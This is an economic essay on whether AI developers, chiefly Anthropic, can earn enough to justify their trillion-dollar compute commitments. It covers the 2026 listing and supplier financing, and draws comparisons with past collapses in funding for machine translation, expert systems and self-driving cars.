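Mint's *Anthropic's $1 trillion AI bet* sets out a calculation by the Financial Times' Unhedged newsletter of the revenue Anthropic alone would need to justify its compute spending. The calculation treats about $1 trillion of future compute commitments as if Anthropic had already invested them, and assumes a required return of 20%, or $200 billion a year after tax. At a 17% tax rate, that takes $241 billion of profit before tax, which at a 40% operating margin takes $602 billion of revenue. This revenue figure is probably too high, because much of the $1 trillion is rent for computing services. A company already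 deducts that rent when calculating its operating profit, so requiring a return on it as well counts the same money twice.

*The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (econjared, 2026) starts from the share price and argues that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $519 billion by 2031 to justify a value of $2 trillion. It assumes a 10% annual return, a share price of 21.3 times earnings and a net margin of 23.7%. Over five years, those assumptions actually give about $640 billion for a value of $2 trillion, and about $480 billion for $1.5 trillion, the value at which Anthropic sold its shares. Even $480 billion is more than twice the annual revenue the company reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade. But a different multiple of earnings would change these estimates a lot, and investors may expect faster growth after 2031.

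All this spending doesn't imply one shared belief, because investors with very different expectations for AI could be buying the same shares. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) built scenarios to match the range of industry forecasts. In these scenarios, by 2030, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative growth and makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy.

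### Who pays in the meantime

Until that revenue arrives, money from other sources has to cover the difference. The largest source has been the profits of big technology firms. ServerNews reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle may spend $780 billion on capital in 2026, nearly five times as much as three years earlier. They earned most of that money from advertising, online shopping and ordinary software, so wages saved by AI can have paid for only a small part of the spending.

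Those profits no longer cover the five companies' capital spending, which Truthdig puts at over $800 billion. It reports that this spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. The companies increasingly fill the gap with debt and new shares, as The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI* described in July 2026. A profitable company can fund research for years on its founder's hunch, but once it borrows, it also has to convince lenders that it can repay them.

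Venture capital funds, sovereign wealth funds and the technology companies paid for the developers' early growth. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion in its last private funding round, in the spring of 2026.

#### Suppliers as lenders

Some of the developers' money comes from the companies that sell them compute. By October 2025, Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic and Amazon had invested $8 billion, while both supplied it with chips and data centres, according to Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025). If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends it on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid anything. The arrangement is harmless if the developer later earns enough from its own customers, but otherwise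 the supplier has given up its chips for shares in a failing company.

Under a recent arrangement, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys $63 billion of equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of a Fortune report. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to bring the lenders' recovery to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the other $11 billion.

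Anthropic can also pay Broadcom with up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses agreed revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may take shares at 85% of their market price. This kind of supplier finance lets a developer grow before its revenue can fund the growth, but risks raising its borrowing costs when sales are weak. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system.

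#### The listing

Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 let the general public help fund AI developers. The Business Times reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, less than the $94 billion implied by Anthropic's own count of shares. The difference is 15%, the usual size of banks' option to buy additional shares, so the larger figure probably includes those shares. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, and Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from Google, Nvidia and other partners.

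The total proceeds of roughly $120 billion are large compared with anything Anthropic has earned, but the company has also promised to spend heavily on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five compute deals with the largest stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver, so the proceeds would last little more than a year if Anthropic spent them only on these deals.

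### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for these commitments range from $518 billion to about $1 trillion, mainly because journalists used different filings and included different contracts.

- **$518 billion, late September.** CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report, took this from a confidential draft of the prospectus. It covers at least a decade of spending with six partners: about $161 billion for Broadcom equipment, $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Musk's xAI, $31 billion for Microsoft and $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. An earlier Reuters report, in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), put all of it in the coming year, which can't be right because the Amazon contract alone runs until 2036.
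- **$542 billion to $567 billion, October.** This adds $417 billion of agreements to $125–150 billion of capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.
- **Up to $807 billion, 26 October.** The Indian Express (2026) credits this tally to The New York Times, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) credits it to MarketWatch. Anthropic had blacked out its own total in the public prospectus. By then it had enlarged its deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google by about $53 billion. Much of the remaining increase seems to come from arrangements whose cost depends on conditions, such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.
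- **$895.4 billion, in the updated prospectus.** This is Anthropic's own figure for its data-centre commitments through 2045.
- **About $1 trillion.** The Financial Times added a further $150–175 billion of commitments, whose exact value nobody could yet determine, to $901 billion that Anthropic had disclosed.

Only part of each of these totals is fixed. In the September figures, the xAI contract allowed cancellation on 90 days' notice. Excluding it and the AMD deal leaves $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which agrees with the share Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. A month later, econjared counted $516 billion of $795 billion as broadly non-cancellable. Truthdig puts non-cancellable commitments at roughly $1 trillion, nearly twice econjared's $516 billion.

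The timing is at least as important as the total. Anthropic has to pay about $700 billion over the next five years, or $140 billion a year on average, according to an accounting firm cited in Mint. Its annualised revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion, and four-fifths of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by use and can cut back at any time. Anthropic therefore has fixed costs but income that could fall, and it can meet those costs only by growing quickly or raising more money.

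### Why firms invest when the return looks poor

A company may sensibly spend more on AI than it expects to earn from AI. Suppose that a search company's existing business is worth $500 billion, and that investing $100 billion in AI will bring in only $80 billion in AI sales. Suppose also that the investment reduces the chance of losing the existing business to a rival with better AI from 20% to 5%. This avoids an expected loss of $75 billion, so the investment's full benefit is $155 billion. An outsider who counted only AI sales would see a $20 billion loss.

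Such fears have some basis. According to The Decoder, new models and reports of banks automating jobs helped trigger a fall in the shares of established software companies. But if every company invests in AI to protect itself, they may together pay for a lot of AI research while each still faces rivals as strong as before.

A small chance of a vast market can also justify spending if the company can stop when the research fails. Suppose that $50 billion of research has a 5% chance of revealing a product worth $2 trillion, which would then cost another $500 billion to build. A company that can stop after the research pays $50 billion for a 5% chance of gaining $1.5 trillion, which is worth $75 billion on average. If it has to commit all $550 billion at the outset, it gets back only $100 billion on average. The option to stop may explain the first billions that investors put into AI developers.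 This reasoning is a much weaker explanation for contracts that a developer can't cancel, unless the developer's shareholders expect lenders and suppliers to bear part of the loss.

#### A bubble that leaves something behind

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that investors could overprice AI and still leave the economy permanently richer. AI capital can do the work of people, so the return on it falls more slowly than usual as firms accumulate more. The income from this capital goes largely to wealthy owners, who save much of it. Their saving eventually lowers interest rates, which makes further investment easier to justify.

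An economy can therefore settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If it starts in the first state and investors price everything correctly, it stays there. If investors become too optimistic for a while, share prices rise and firms build more AI capital. Interest rates also rise, because owners have to put off consumption to pay for the construction. If the optimism ends before capital passes a certain threshold, the economy returns to the first state. If it ends later, share prices fall, but rational investors maintain the capital. In this second state, wages are higher and interest rates lower than before the boom.

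The argument has changed since the NBER published it in January 2026. Caballero first described high valuations as rational but fragile, lasting only while investors' beliefs stayed coordinated. In the June version, the move to the high state requires overvaluation. The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed, and it can't be used to predict whether the present boom will last long enough. The short life of chips also makes it hard to stay above the threshold. Railways lasted for decades after their investors had lost their money, but if firms stopped buying servers with a six-year life, half the stock would be gone in three years. The boom's legacy is permanent only if owners keep replacing the equipment after the optimism has gone.

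Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could be financed without workers' savings. Suppose an economy produces $100. Workers receive $55 and save 10% of it, owners of ordinary capital receive $35 and save 30%, and owners of AI receive $10 and save 40%. The owners save $14.50 in total, so if continued automation needs $18 of investment, workers must provide the other $3.50. Now suppose automation lowers workers' income to $38 and raises AI owners' income to $25, while total output slips to $98. The owners then save $20.50, more than the $18 needed, even though the economy has shrunk slightly.

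Both theories explain how saved wages could return as investment through the savings of the machines' owners, even if the developer captured little at first. They don't explain how an individual developer could pay next year's costs.

Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (2025) claims that the strategy of adding ever more compute must fail and that the data-centre bubble will burst. Storm later added, in Truthdig, the problem of lost demand that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model. CEPR's *The AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) describes high share prices as a bet on, among other things, faster productivity growth than any seen before. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, argued in 2025 that today's companies have more capital and clearer ways to earn money than dot-com companies had, though she thought the useful life of their equipment was an open question.

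The sceptics have a strong case that revenue may arrive too late to justify present share prices, but that is a much weaker claim than "must fail". Even if share prices halved, developers could still have much more money for research than they had in 2024, although a developer that had to pay $140 billion a year would be in serious trouble.

### Other reasons to pay for AI

Saved wages are one of several hoped-for sources of revenue. Bain expects existing kinds of AI service to bring in at most $1.8 trillion of its $6 trillion, including consumer subscriptions and advertising as well as tools for programming, sales and customer service. According to ServerNews, Bain expects up to another $200 billion from search advertising, about $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and industrial automation, and up to $900 billion from robotics and simulation. That leaves $2.7 trillion or more for products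 that don't exist yet, such as new drugs and battery materials. Robots and driverless lorries also replace paid work, so labour-saving uses could provide up to about half of the $6 trillion, though Bain's categories don't allow a closer estimate.

Advertising is the clearest motive for AI spending other than saving labour. Meta sold hardly any AI to employers before 2026, yet it was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely to choose better posts and advertisements for its users. Cloud sales are harder to count as a separate motive. Amazon profits from renting out chips whatever its customers do with them, but many of those customers hope to save labour.

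Governments have bought little AI compared with what companies spend on it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about a thousandth of what the largest technology companies may spend on capital in 2026. Secret budgets could add to government spending, and governments also help through cheap land, quick permits and limits on foreign rivals. National prestige may matter more in the Gulf, where state funds have invested in AI partly to build an industry at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, is a partner in OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project.

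Scientific curiosity motivates little of the funding for AI research, but it affects what talented people choose to work on. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he says he found with Claude. The $1 million prize is too small to interest a company with Anthropic's costs, though the publicity must be worth more.

Belief in a mission can make people accept risks that an ordinary investor would refuse. Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes after the listing, and a trust with no stake in the company's profits can appoint most of the board. The Indian Express reports that the company also delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve security, which is some evidence that it will give up revenue for other aims. But a founder who believes the world needs his company to build AI safely has a strong reason to raise as much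 money as he can, and the largest sums are available to people who promise to automate work.

Since a single data centre can serve all these purposes, total spending doesn't show how much goes to each. Prices and payrolls would be better evidence. If customers are buying replacements for labour, developers should be able to charge more for the same task where the people who used to do it were better paid, and customers' payrolls should fall relative to their output as their AI bills rise. If firms in countries that make dismissal difficult buy as much AI as similar firms elsewhere, cutting staff is probably not their main reason for buying it. The best test of the motives that don't depend on employers would be a year in which companies stopped buying AI to save labour. Meta would presumably go on improving its advertisements, and armies would go on buying targeting software, but a developer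 with contracts like Anthropic's would soon run out of money.

The few AI budgets that companies have disclosed give mixed evidence. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, says his team's compute costs far more than its employees, so saving on their wages can't be the main reason for buying it. Uber caps its AI spending per employee, which suggests that its managers think of AI as equipment for their staff. A firm that wanted to replace its employees would be unlikely to set a budget that shrinks whenever one leaves.

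## Times when the motive remained and the money stopped

Employers have wanted cheaper labour for as long as AI research has existed, yet funders have abandoned large parts of that research several times. This suggests that the wish to save on wages is not enough to sustain funding.

### Machine translation

In the 1950s, US military and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, but few American scientists knew Russian. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences, using 250 words and six grammar rules. According to *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001), the demonstration had little scientific value but impressed people enough to start large-scale funding. Translators expected to lose their jobs, and many of the researchers agreed, according to a separate article by Hutchins (2001).

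Ten years later the agencies set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them on this research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending on the research at about $20 million, of which the Defense Department had paid $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks that only $12–13 million was spent on translation research in the United States, because the total includes computer equipment, general linguistics and the committee's own cost of $59,000.

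No program could yet translate ordinary scientific text without a person to correct it. One system translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". The committee pointed out that the 1954 translations read better than anything the newer systems produced, because the earlier developers had picked sentences that suited their program.

#### What a translation cost

*Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, an appendix to the committee's report from the National Academies Press, compares costs for a hypothetical agency whose 50 analysts each read 1,000 words of Russian a day, or 11 million words a year in total.

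| Method | Cost per year | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | $440,000 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $350,000 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $240,000 | Fair |
| Machine output corrected by people | $400,000 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine output | over $80,000 | Unsatisfactory |

The Joint Publications Research Service was a government office that sent work to specialists who translated part-time at home. Corrected machine translations cost about 1.7 times as much as the service's, and the true figure was higher because the estimate left out overheads. The machine would also have saved little labour, since the agency would have needed 22 people to run it and correct its output, instead of 25 staff translators, and 14 of the 22 would have had to know Russian.

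Uncorrected output was much cheaper, but it took twice as long to read. The committee therefore charged the reader's time against the saving. A human translation cost $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words and a machine translation $7.63. Each reader of the machine version lost about five minutes, worth 80 cents at $10 an hour. With N readers, the saving per 1,000 words was

$21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80 × N

Leaving translations unchecked would have passed the cost of checking on to the readers, whose salaries came out of the same government budget. With one reader, this would have saved the agency $13.17, but with 18 readers it would have lost money. At one agency, about 90% of translated documents went out in 175 copies, and at that number the loss comes to $126.

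The calculation is uncertain. Many of those 175 copies probably went unread. The committee also cited another study, in which people read raw machine output only 21% more slowly than a human translation. At that rate, the machine would have saved money with up to about 65 readers, perhaps 80. But those readers also understood the machine output 25 to 29% less well on the study's measure, and the formula doesn't account for the consequences of misunderstanding a paper about radiation.

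In the committee's own trial with 23 translators, the four fastest all worked more slowly when they corrected a machine's translation than when they translated from scratch. Just over half of the others worked faster. An agency that could hire good translators therefore had little reason to buy the machine.

#### Too many translators

Good translators were easy to hire. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in an average month. Federal translators earned about $6,850 a year, compared with $9,000 for government scientists. ALPAC said it was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanise a depressed trade of fewer than 5,000 people.

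The committee had better arguments than this one. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation, but a machine that halved that bill would have repaid all $20 million of research in about three years. The research looked like a bad investment mainly because nobody could say when, or whether, it would produce a usable translation.

The committee wanted some research on language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the average yearly spending on machine translation. But Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that for years after the report an interest in the subject was almost shameful. A few projects survived, such as one at Wayne State University that lasted until 1972.

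Work continued elsewhere, especially where translators were scarce. Canada's policy of using both English and French created more demand for translation than the market could meet. From 1976 a Canadian program called Météo translated weather forecasts, whose vocabulary and grammar are limited enough for simple rules to work. In the same year the European Commission bought Systran, a general system that the US Air Force had used since 1970. Both cases support the view that costly or scarce labour sustains research, but they also show that research depends heavily on buyers who can use an imperfect product. Around 1989, IBM began to get good results with programs that learned from large collections of translated text, the method that eventually replaced hand-written rules.

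### The Lighthill report

In Britain the doubts concerned AI as a whole. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. According to John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the council wanted help deciding on grant requests. Lighthill, who had no background in AI, spent 39 working days on the review and charged £491.40.

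The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey and comments by four other scientists. Lighthill divided AI into advanced automation, which aimed to replace people at particular tasks; computer models of the brain and nervous system; and a "bridge" between the two, which consisted mostly of building robots. He used "robot" to mean a machine that imitated some human ability but wasn't intended to replace anyone in useful work. Typical examples played draughts or stacked coloured blocks on a table.

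He was hardest on the robots, but automation also disappointed him, even in areas where he saw "great economic incentives", such as speech recognition and translation. He thought the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wholly wasted.

Lighthill's general explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster lets the program look only three steps further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs worked well only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem, so success in one field did little to help in the next.

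He also compared AI with ordinary engineering. Smith's Aviation had built an automatic landing system by classical methods, and the British authorities had certified it after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million. American newspapers were automating at the same time. ALPAC found about 200 computers in use or on order in the world's printing industry, and noted that industry had developed the programs for justifying lines and hyphenating words itself. Firms were spending money on machines to save labour, but they did not need to spend it on AI.

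The council gave some weight to practical value as well as to science. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He also finds that the council steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Researchers at Edinburgh were then pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) suggests that the council worried about costs. But neither Lighthill nor the council seems to have estimated how much paid work AI might replace, and with no product in sight, such an estimate would have made little difference.

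British confidence in AI stayed low for almost a decade. Funding returned through the Alvey Programme, which grew partly out of a meeting in September 1982. The programme's backers feared that Japan, which had just announced an ambitious national computing project, would take the lead. They were also impressed by the first AI programs that companies were using to make money.

### Expert systems

These programs, called expert systems, followed Lighthill's observation that success required detailed knowledge of a narrow field. Engineers interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if this is true, do that". Companies hoped to give ordinary staff the judgement of specialists who were expensive, hard to find and close to retirement.

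The best-known example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in the late 1970s. DEC's customers could order a computer in thousands of combinations, and technicians had to check that each order included the right cables, cabinets and power supplies. When a technician missed something, DEC often had to supply the part free. One of XCON's rules might add a power supply to an order if a cabinet held a disk drive and had no power left to run it.

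By 1986 XCON had processed some 80,000 orders, and 95 to 98% of its results were correct. Published estimates of what it saved DEC, largely from DEC itself, range from $25 million to more than $40 million a year. They include savings from faster assembly and fewer missing parts as well as technicians' time. Even the higher figure was only about half a per cent of DEC's annual sales, but the savings were still an excellent return on a program that had started with fewer than 800 rules.

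DEC kept bringing out new products, and by 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year. If each of those 3,100 changes took an engineer one day, at a cost of $300, DEC would have spent $930,000 a year on maintenance, far less than the $25 million it saved. A manufacturer with an equally complicated catalogue but one-fiftieth of the sales would have saved only $500,000 and lost money. A change could also take much longer than a day, because a new rule might conflict with any of the thousands already there.

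Other companies found that they couldn't copy DEC's success cheaply. XCON's rules were no use for approving loans or diagnosing a faulty engine, so each new system needed its own interviews with experts, who often couldn't explain how they reached a decision. The programs also failed abruptly when a case fell outside their rules, whereas a human expert would usually have noticed that something was odd. Small systems had fewer of these problems. The chemical company DuPont had about 100 in use by 1988, and they reportedly saved $10 million a year, or $100,000 each.

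#### The market for Lisp machines

Many expert systems were written in the programming language Lisp, which ran slowly on most computers of the early 1980s. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and a few larger firms therefore sold computers designed for it, at tens of thousands of dollars each. Their market collapsed around 1987, because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun had become fast enough to run Lisp and cost less. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. The US military's research agency, another major source of money, cut its AI funding in the same period.

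Employers still wanted scarce expertise, but the Lisp machine makers failed because many of their customers could run the same programs on cheaper computers. DEC went on using XCON, and banks and insurers still use rules to approve routine applications. But expert systems never again attracted large investments. Investors returned to AI on a comparable scale only in the 2010s, after researchers had shown that neural networks could learn from examples what engineers had tried to write down.

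### Self-driving vehicles

The potential gain from automating driving was far larger than from automating translation. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' May 2023 survey, about 2 million heavy lorry drivers earned an average of $56,000 a year, or more than $110 billion in total. Taxi and delivery drivers' wages would add tens of billions, and a driverless lorry could also work through the night.

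Google began its self-driving car project in 2009. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of them. But the project, by then called Waymo, did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix.

A good demonstration is weak evidence that a car is ready for service. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 10,000 miles. It will complete a ten-mile demonstration safely 99.9% of the time, but a fleet of these cars driving a million miles a week will make 100 serious mistakes a week.

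A nearly finished self-driving car also earned almost nothing, because as long as a person had to sit behind the wheel in case of trouble, the company paid for a driver as well as the sensors. Moving that person to a control room helps only if each one can look after many cars. Suppose a taxi driver costs $25 an hour, a remote assistant $30, and the sensors and computers $5 for every hour of driving. Automation then adds $10 an hour to the cost of each car if every car needs its own assistant, but saves $17 if one assistant can cover ten cars. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, employed about one and a half people for each vehicle.

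#### Who gave up and who stayed

By 2022 companies had raised about $100 billion for self-driving technology, according to a McKinsey estimate in Bloomberg Businessweek. Several of the largest projects then ended or had already changed hands:

- Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020 and invested $400 million in the buyer as part of the deal. One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in 2018.
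- Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in October 2022, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.
- General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. In October 2023 a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California had suspended its permits.

These companies still wanted to save on drivers, but Ford and General Motors moved engineers to driver-assistance systems, which steer on some roads while the driver watches. Carmakers can sell such systems straight away because the customer does the watching unpaid.

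Waymo carried on because its parent company, Alphabet, could cover its losses from advertising profits. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and another $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion. By then it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in several American cities. If the average fare was $20, those rides brought in a little over $400 million a year, so the February investment equalled nearly forty years of fares at that rate. Baidu was running a service of roughly the same size in China, and Aurora had begun hauling freight without a driver in Texas.

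Across the industry, the shortage of money lasted only about two years, from 2022 to 2024, but Argo's employees and investors gained little from the recovery. After about seventeen years and well over $100 billion, driverless vehicles had replaced only a tiny fraction of the world's paid driving. An investor who predicted in 2009 that the prospect of saving drivers' wages would sustain the research was right, but could easily have backed the wrong company.

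### Partial success and patient owners

The value of the work to be automated does not explain which projects kept their funding. Automating driving was worth thousands of times as much as automating Russian translation, yet Ford and General Motors both stopped funding their robotaxi projects. DEC kept funding XCON, although the system replaced the work of a fairly small group of technicians.

The usefulness of a partly successful product explains more about why funding stopped or continued. XCON could get one order in 20 wrong and still pay for itself, because a technician could correct the order before it shipped. Correcting a bad machine translation took about as long as producing a good translation, and nobody can correct a self-driving car's mistake after a crash. Météo's designers made a limited translation program useful by applying it only to weather bulletins, which were simple enough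 for it to handle.

Funders' patience mattered most when partial success was worth little. Alphabet had a profitable business to pay for Waymo, and its founders controlled the shareholder vote. The American agencies that funded machine translation research wanted to cut costs or meet an operational need, and after a decade had little to show for it. General Motors had to weigh Cruise each year against new vehicle models it could sell the next.

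#### What has changed

Today's AI developers can sell products long before those products can do a whole job, whereas Waymo had no comparable income for its first decade. A programmer can use a model that is often wrong, because tests catch many of its mistakes, and her employer pays for the model while still employing her. Selling these products lets developers learn from customers and gives investors something to judge besides demonstrations, though the revenue doesn't prove that full automation will come.

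Today's methods also carry over from one task to another, so Lighthill's complaint that only narrow programs work no longer holds. The grammar rules used for translation in 1966 and XCON's rules for configuring computers each applied to only one task. A general model can do both, and training it on one task often helps a little with others. If the model's legal work turns out to need too much checking, its developer can still sell it to programmers.

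But if large general models stopped improving, work on many tasks would slow at once because it relies on the same method, and investors would probably leave the whole field. When expert systems disappointed their owners, other companies could still develop translation or speech recognition by other methods.

Models still complete tasks in demonstrations before employers use them for that work. An employer who watches a model complete a task learns as little about its rare failures as a passenger did from one safe driverless ride through Austin. Cheaper products can still ruin a supplier whose customers are doing well, as Sun's workstations did to Symbolics. Open-weight models that are good enough for most office work could do the same to a developer that depends on high prices.

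Today's funders may be no more patient than earlier ones. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can fund AI with profits from their other businesses, as Alphabet funded Waymo, though they now borrow as well. Anthropic has no older business to fall back on, and its commitments to suppliers mean it could not wait a decade for customers the way Waymo did.

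## How funding becomes capability and capability becomes revenue

Anthropic can't wait a decade for customers, so it has to turn money into better models quickly and then sell them. Most of the money goes to compute and infrastructure, which accounted for $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

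Serving customers takes a fairly small part of this compute. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that it took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year. Most of the other $6.5 billion went to research and training.

Research consists largely of experiments. A team might try twenty changes to its training method on small models, then use the two that help in the final training run, which produces the model it sells. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar. The cost of the final run, which newspapers often quote as the cost of a model, therefore leaves out most of what the developer paid for it.

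Staff are the next large cost. A 2024 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model, though that share has probably fallen. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, to about 5,300, while its compute spending grew by 329% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

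Data seems to cost much less than compute, although developers don't publish what they spend on it. Mercor's sales to all model makers in the first half of 2026 came to about $560 million, equal to 6% of Anthropic's compute bill.

OpenAI's costs follow the same pattern. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors summarises leaked OpenAI accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier.

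### What ten times the compute buys

Developers spend so much on compute because its effect on a model is unusually predictable. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as compute and data increase. In the best-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, part of the error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining, avoidable error. If the avoidable error starts at 100, it falls to 70 with ten times the compute, 49 with a hundred times and 34 with a thousand times.

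Employers don't pay for a lower error in predicting text, so a measure of what models can do is more useful here. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its relation to compute as roughly

ECI = constant + 6.5 × ln(training compute × algorithmic efficiency)

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of capability. If it triples, a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute. The product in brackets is called effective compute. By this formula, one more point takes about 17% more effective compute, and 15 more points take ten times as much. A developer that spent $1 billion on its last training run would have to spend $10 billion to gain 15 points and $100 billion to gain 30, unless chips became cheaper or its methods improved.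 Steady progress on the index therefore requires effective compute to keep multiplying, through larger budgets or better methods.

Compute and efficiency have both multiplied so far. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main estimates of each, and Epoch AI publishes the trend in the index.

| What is growing | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4 to 5 times |
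| The world's total AI computing capacity | about 3.3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, first stage of training only | about 3 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency, whole training process | 3.5 to 10 times |
| Best ECI score, September 2024 to September 2026 | about 14 points |

If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the formula predicts a gain of 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measured. About eight of the 15 points come from compute and seven from better methods. Better methods also require funding, since researchers need salaries and compute for experiments.

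The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, so the two parts tend to add up to the right total. Developers have also disclosed little about training compute since 2024. The wide range of efficiency estimates matters a great deal because, if efficiency improved tenfold a year, better methods alone would deliver 15 points.

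### From better models to sales

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence that capability produces revenue. The table combines figures from The Indian Express, Financial Express and Sacra, with the second quarter's compute bill calculated from the ratio Sacra gives.

| | First half 2025 | First half 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
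| Compute | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 201% | 55% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | −$2.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In early 2025, Anthropic was spending two dollars on compute for each dollar that customers paid. A year later, revenue covered all of its compute and nearly all of its other costs, including research. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that the company had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had about $131 billion of it. Its contracts for future compute are much larger than that balance.

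Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then returned to a loss in the third. CNN Chile reports two main reasons for the loss. Anthropic had to rent $5 billion of compute on short contracts, which cost considerably more than long ones, and it recorded $2 billion of charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit. The compute rental is more worrying because it shows how a compute shortage can raise a developer's costs. If short contracts cost 50% more than long ones, the premium was about $1.7 billion, three times the quarter's loss.

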